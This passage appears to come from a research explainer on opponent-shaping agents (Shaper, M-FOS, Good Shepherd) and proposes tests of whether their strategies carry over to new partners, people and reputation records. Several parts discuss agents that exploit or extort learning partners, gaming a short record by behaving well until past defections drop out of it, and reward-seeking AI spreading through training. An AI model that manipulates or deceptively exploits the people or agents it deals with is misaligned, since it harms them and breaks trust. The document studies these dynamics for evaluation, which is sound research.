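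In their experiment with three starting policies, Garcia Segura and colleagues tested each shaper only with the partner it had trained with. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shapers averaged 3.99, 3.95 and 3.98 per round, and none of the partners averaged more than 0.07. These results show that the training method is robust to different starting policies, but not that a trained shaper can handle a new partner.

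A designer could use the same models to test transfer with little extra work. They would restore the three partners' original weights and run each shaper, without further training, for one meta-episode against each partner. That gives nine pairings, three familiar and six new. If the shapers do about as well in the new pairings as in the familiar ones, their habit carries over to partners with different starting policies.

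Whether the investment carries over to new partners matters for a risk that Garcia Segura and colleagues describe. They warn that language-model agents that keep training on their interactions could be exploited by opponents with no knowledge of the agents or control over them. Such an opponent would rarely get to practise against its target for a whole training run, so it would need a habit that works on agents it hasn't trained against.

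### A partner that stops learning

A partner can also look familiar at first and then behave in a way that never occurred in training. The table shows both players' scores from Khan and colleagues' test with a partner that stops learning after two inner episodes.

| Agent | Agent's score per move | Partner's score per move | Agent cooperates | Partner cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With memory across inner episodes | −0.8 | −2.0 | 40% | 80% |
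| Without it | −1.25 | −1.75 | 42% | 58% |

The cooperation rates follow from the scores, by the formula given earlier for this game. (The paper's table calls the second agent Shaper without context, while the plots for the same test show the Good Shepherd. Neither can remember earlier inner episodes.)

Khan and colleagues conclude from Shaper's switch towards defection that a shaper needs memory across inner episodes to notice the change. The scores only partly support this. Judging by the scores, Shaper still cooperated on about 40% of moves, nearly as often as the agent without memory. The two agents' scores differ mostly because partners cooperated much more with Shaper.

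Shaper may have made its partners more cooperative in the first two inner episodes, before they stopped learning. It may also have been better at getting a fixed partner to cooperate. To separate these explanations, a designer can save a set of partners when they stop learning and test both agents against the same set. Any remaining difference must then come from how the agents respond to fixed partners.

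### Other shapers

Khan and colleagues also paired their trained agents with one another in the grid prisoner's dilemma. The agents had trained only against naive learners. Each score below is the reward per inner episode for the agent named at the start of the row, averaged over five seeds.

| | Against Shaper | Against Good Shepherd | Against M-FOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper | 16.48 | 28.61 | 7.32 |
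| Good Shepherd | 20.23 | 0 | 1.91 |
| M-FOS | 5.08 | 1.35 | 16.25 |

When Shaper and M-FOS played each other, each earned about a third of its reward against a naive learner. Their combined reward was 12.40, only slightly more than the 11.12 for two naive learners. In Lee and colleagues' Chicken tournament, the same two methods did even worse together and crashed on most moves. A habit learned against naive learners therefore doesn't reliably carry over to other shapers.

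Two copies of Shaper paired together earned 16.48 each, about three times as much as naive learners, and two copies of M-FOS did almost as well. But a copy is an unusual new partner because it has the same training and behavior as the agent it plays against. A designer who tests a shaper only against itself could miss the poor result between Shaper and M-FOS.

The Good Shepherd had the opposite problem. Two copies playing each other earned exactly 0 in every seed. Players in this game earn reward only when they interact, which they can do only after both have picked up a coin, so the two copies probably never interacted.

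Khan and colleagues take these results as evidence that Shaper finds more robust policies, and Shaper did earn more than M-FOS in each direct comparison. But none of the agents updated its weights during these games, so the results show little about investment. The Good Shepherd also has no memory, so nothing Shaper did could change its policy. Shaper's 28.61, the highest score in the table, must come from responding well to a fixed policy.

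A stricter test would let the other shaper's weights change between inner episodes and compare Shaper with a version trained to maximise its reward in each inner episode separately. If Shaper invests successfully, it should earn less reward than that version at first and more later.

### People

People differ from the training partners more than any of these agents do, because people don't learn by the gradient steps that shapers train against. Balaguer and colleagues tested their method on people in a game where four participants each receive an endowment of money and choose how much to put into a common pool. The pool grows by a factor of 1.6, and an agent called the *mechanism* decides how to divide it among them. The mechanism's reward is the participants' average payoff.

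If the mechanism divides the pool equally, a participant who contributes one coin gets back only 0.4, so each participant is tempted to contribute nothing. Yet every coin contributed adds 0.6 to the group's total. In the human study, the endowments were 1.0, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, so the average payoff ranges from 0.55, if nobody contributes, to 0.88, if everyone contributes everything.

Balaguer and colleagues trained the mechanism on simulated participants that made ten learning steps (M = 10). They then recruited 236 groups of four people through crowdsourcing platforms and paid them a bonus based on their earnings. After a tutorial, each group played a ten-round game with equal division, then two more ten-round games, each under either the trained mechanism or one of the simpler rules. The trained mechanism produced higher average payoffs than the simpler rules, both with people and with simulated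 learners.

One of those rules divides the pool in proportion to what each person put in. Each coin contributed then returns 1.6 coins to its owner, so contributing everything is the best choice whatever the others do. No mechanism can improve on full contribution, so the trained mechanism could only do better by raising contributions during the ten rounds, before people had fully worked out the incentives, and a cross-episode objective rewards that.

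However, the mechanism gave up no reward to achieve this. It divides the pool after the participants have contributed, and their total payoff in a round depends only on how much they contribute. Its decision can't change its own reward in that round, so its shortfall is always zero. The study suggests that an agent can learn to influence people by practising on simulated learners, but it doesn't test whether people respond to an investment that lowers the agent's immediate reward.

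The mechanism's goal was also to make participants better off. People who notice that an agent is exploiting them might respond differently, so the result provides little evidence about whether extortion would carry over.

The human data also have weaknesses. When someone dropped out, the researchers replaced that person's choices with random ones, then excluded the random choices from the analysis. This removed 39% of responses, but the people who stayed had still been playing alongside random contributions. Balaguer and colleagues plot the human results with standard errors and report no test of statistical significance.

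### Would more varied partners help?

A designer who wants a habit that works on new partners might train the shaper with more kinds of partner. *Physics of RL*, a post about a mathematical toy model, gives one reason to expect this to work. In the model, a general approach called reward-seeking competes with local skills, each of which works in one training environment. A reward-seeking AI system reasons about what will earn reward and then does it.

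In the model, training reinforces whichever approach earns more, and each approach improves as the system uses it. What the system learns in one environment also transfers to similar ones. Adding environments gives a general approach more chances to benefit from this transfer. In simulations, reward-seeking could start out rarer and still take over if the training was varied enough. This result depends on the assumptions that reward-seeking helps on average and transfers at least as well as the local skills.

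The post notes that much of its discussion applies to any pattern of reasoning that helps in enough of the training. A shaper's general approach might be to find out how a partner learns and invest if that is worthwhile, while the local skill would be a fixed routine for one kind of partner. Training with varied partners should favour the general approach if investing is worthwhile with enough of them. If most partners can't learn, or learn too slowly for the investment to return a benefit within the horizon, more variety could instead weaken the habit of investing.

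The model has only been simulated. It also assumes that progress in the general approach is unrelated to progress in the local skill, which fits shapers poorly because a shaper in a grid game has to learn to move and collect coins whichever approach it takes.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on real training runs. A designer could treat early investment as the trait and track it during training.

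A direct experiment would train separate shapers on one, two, four and eight kinds of learner, with the same total amount of play for each shaper. The kinds could differ in learning rate, network or algorithm. Each shaper would then play against a kind that none had trained with. If variety helps, those trained on more kinds should recover more of their early losses against the new kind.

### When a new partner knows about an old one

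The usual training loop gives partners no information about how the agent treated earlier partners, so a designer has to add a way to share it. This could work as it does in the chain-store game, where every competitor knows what happened in earlier towns, so one price war can deter many of them.

A channel can make an investment worthwhile even when one partner alone would not justify it. In the earlier Chicken example, which uses Lu and colleagues' payoffs and invented learning speeds, standing firm takes 33 inner episodes to break even. If M is only 20, a shaper that stands firm against one new partner earns −44.64 in total, while one that always concedes earns −20, so conceding is better.

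Now suppose a second partner can read the record of the first 20 inner episodes and therefore begins by swerving with probability 0.99. Standing firm against this partner earns 18.99:

| | First partner | Second partner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand firm, no record | −44.64 | −44.64 | −89.28 |
| Stand firm, record available | −44.64 | 18.99 | −25.65 |
| Always concede | −20 | −20 | −40 |

With the record, standing firm earns 14.35 points more than conceding over the two partners. But the shaper will learn this only if its training objective adds up the returns from both. If the optimiser scores each partner separately, as M-FOS does, standing firm with the first partner still scores worse than conceding.

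A record of past play doesn't always help the agent it describes. In Chicken, an agent that appears resolute benefits when new partners see its record, because it really will go straight. But an agent that appears exploitable at first relies on partners not knowing what it does later. In the prisoner's dilemma, a new partner that had seen Shaper leave an earlier partner with −2.8 per move could refuse to cooperate and guarantee itself at least −2 per move.

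The details of the record therefore matter. A running count of outcomes, for instance, can't show that an agent cooperated first and defected later. A record that covers only the last few inner episodes would let the agent behave well until its earlier defections drop out of the record, then exploit a new partner.

An accurate record is also useless to a partner that can't interpret it. A newly initialised network doesn't associate a history of swerving with what will happen next. It has to learn this by playing with many agents who have different records and whose records predict how they play. A language model can interpret a record in its prompt without such training, although the wording of the record could affect its response.

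Shared parameters can carry the investment over to a new partner without a record or an identity. If the new partner starts with an old partner's weights, it has already learned to swerve or cooperate. But it may do so with everyone, and then a stranger benefits from the shaper's investment as much as the shaper does.

### A test with three conditions

The following test measures both the habit and the standing. The shaper's weights stay fixed throughout.

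1. Run the shaper for M inner episodes against partner A, which learns as usual. Save A's final weights and the full record of play.
2. Clear the shaper's memory and introduce partner B.
3. Run M more inner episodes in each of three conditions. In the first, B has fresh weights and no information. In the second, B has the same fresh weights, or the same training in reading records, and also receives A's record. In the third, B starts with A's final weights and no record.
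4. In every condition, record how B plays in the first inner episode, before it has updated. Then measure the shaper's shortfall and both players' returns for each inner episode.

If B needs training to read records, B should have that training in the first condition too, with an empty record. Otherwise the experiment would compare a trained partner with an untrained one.

| What B has | Result | What it would show |
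|---|---|---|
| No information | The shaper gives up return early and later recovers more than it lost | The habit works on B |
| No information | The shaper gives up return early and doesn't recover it | The shaper still invests, but its habit doesn't suit B |
| No information | The shaper gives up nothing | The shaper has no general habit, or can influence B at no cost, or has recognised that investing in B won't pay |
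| A's record | B yields or cooperates sooner than without the record | The shaper's standing has helped it with B |
| A's record | B yields or cooperates less than without the record | The shaper's standing has passed to B as a warning |
| A's record | B plays as it does without the record | B can't use the record, or the record contains nothing that matters to it |
| A's weights | B yields to the shaper but not to other agents | B responds to something specific in how the shaper plays |
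| A's weights | B yields to the shaper and to other agents alike | The shaper has changed how B plays in general |

The last two rows require extra runs in which B meets other agents. They also require a control for skill, because A will have learned the basics of the game while playing the shaper. The designer can train a second copy of A against an agent that maximises its reward in each inner episode separately, then give B that copy's weights. Only the difference between the two versions of B is evidence of the shaper's investment.

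Before concluding that B ignores records, the designer should show it accurate records of two simple agents, one that always goes straight and one that always swerves. If B's opening moves are the same against both, it can't read the record, and the test can't measure the shaper's reputation. The designer can also give B another agent's record under the shaper's name. Any change in B's opening moves must then come from the record, because the shaper hasn't changed.

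Clearing the shaper's memory makes the three conditions easier to compare, but a deployed agent might keep its memory, so the designer should repeat the test with the memory intact. A shaper that has just finished exploiting A might keep defecting against an uninformed B, which has not yet learned to cooperate. If it does, its habit of investing in new partners depends on a signal that a new partner has arrived.

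This version of the test shows whether a reputation can pass from one partner to another, but not whether a shaper would learn to build one for that purpose. Testing that requires training two sets of shapers on their total return from A and B together, with B seeing the record of play with A in only one set. The two sets should differ most at the end of play with A. In the prisoner's dilemma, a shaper whose record is hidden from B has an incentive to exploit A in the last few inner episodes. If B will see the record, the shaper should hold back whenever exploiting A would lose it more with B than it gains from A.
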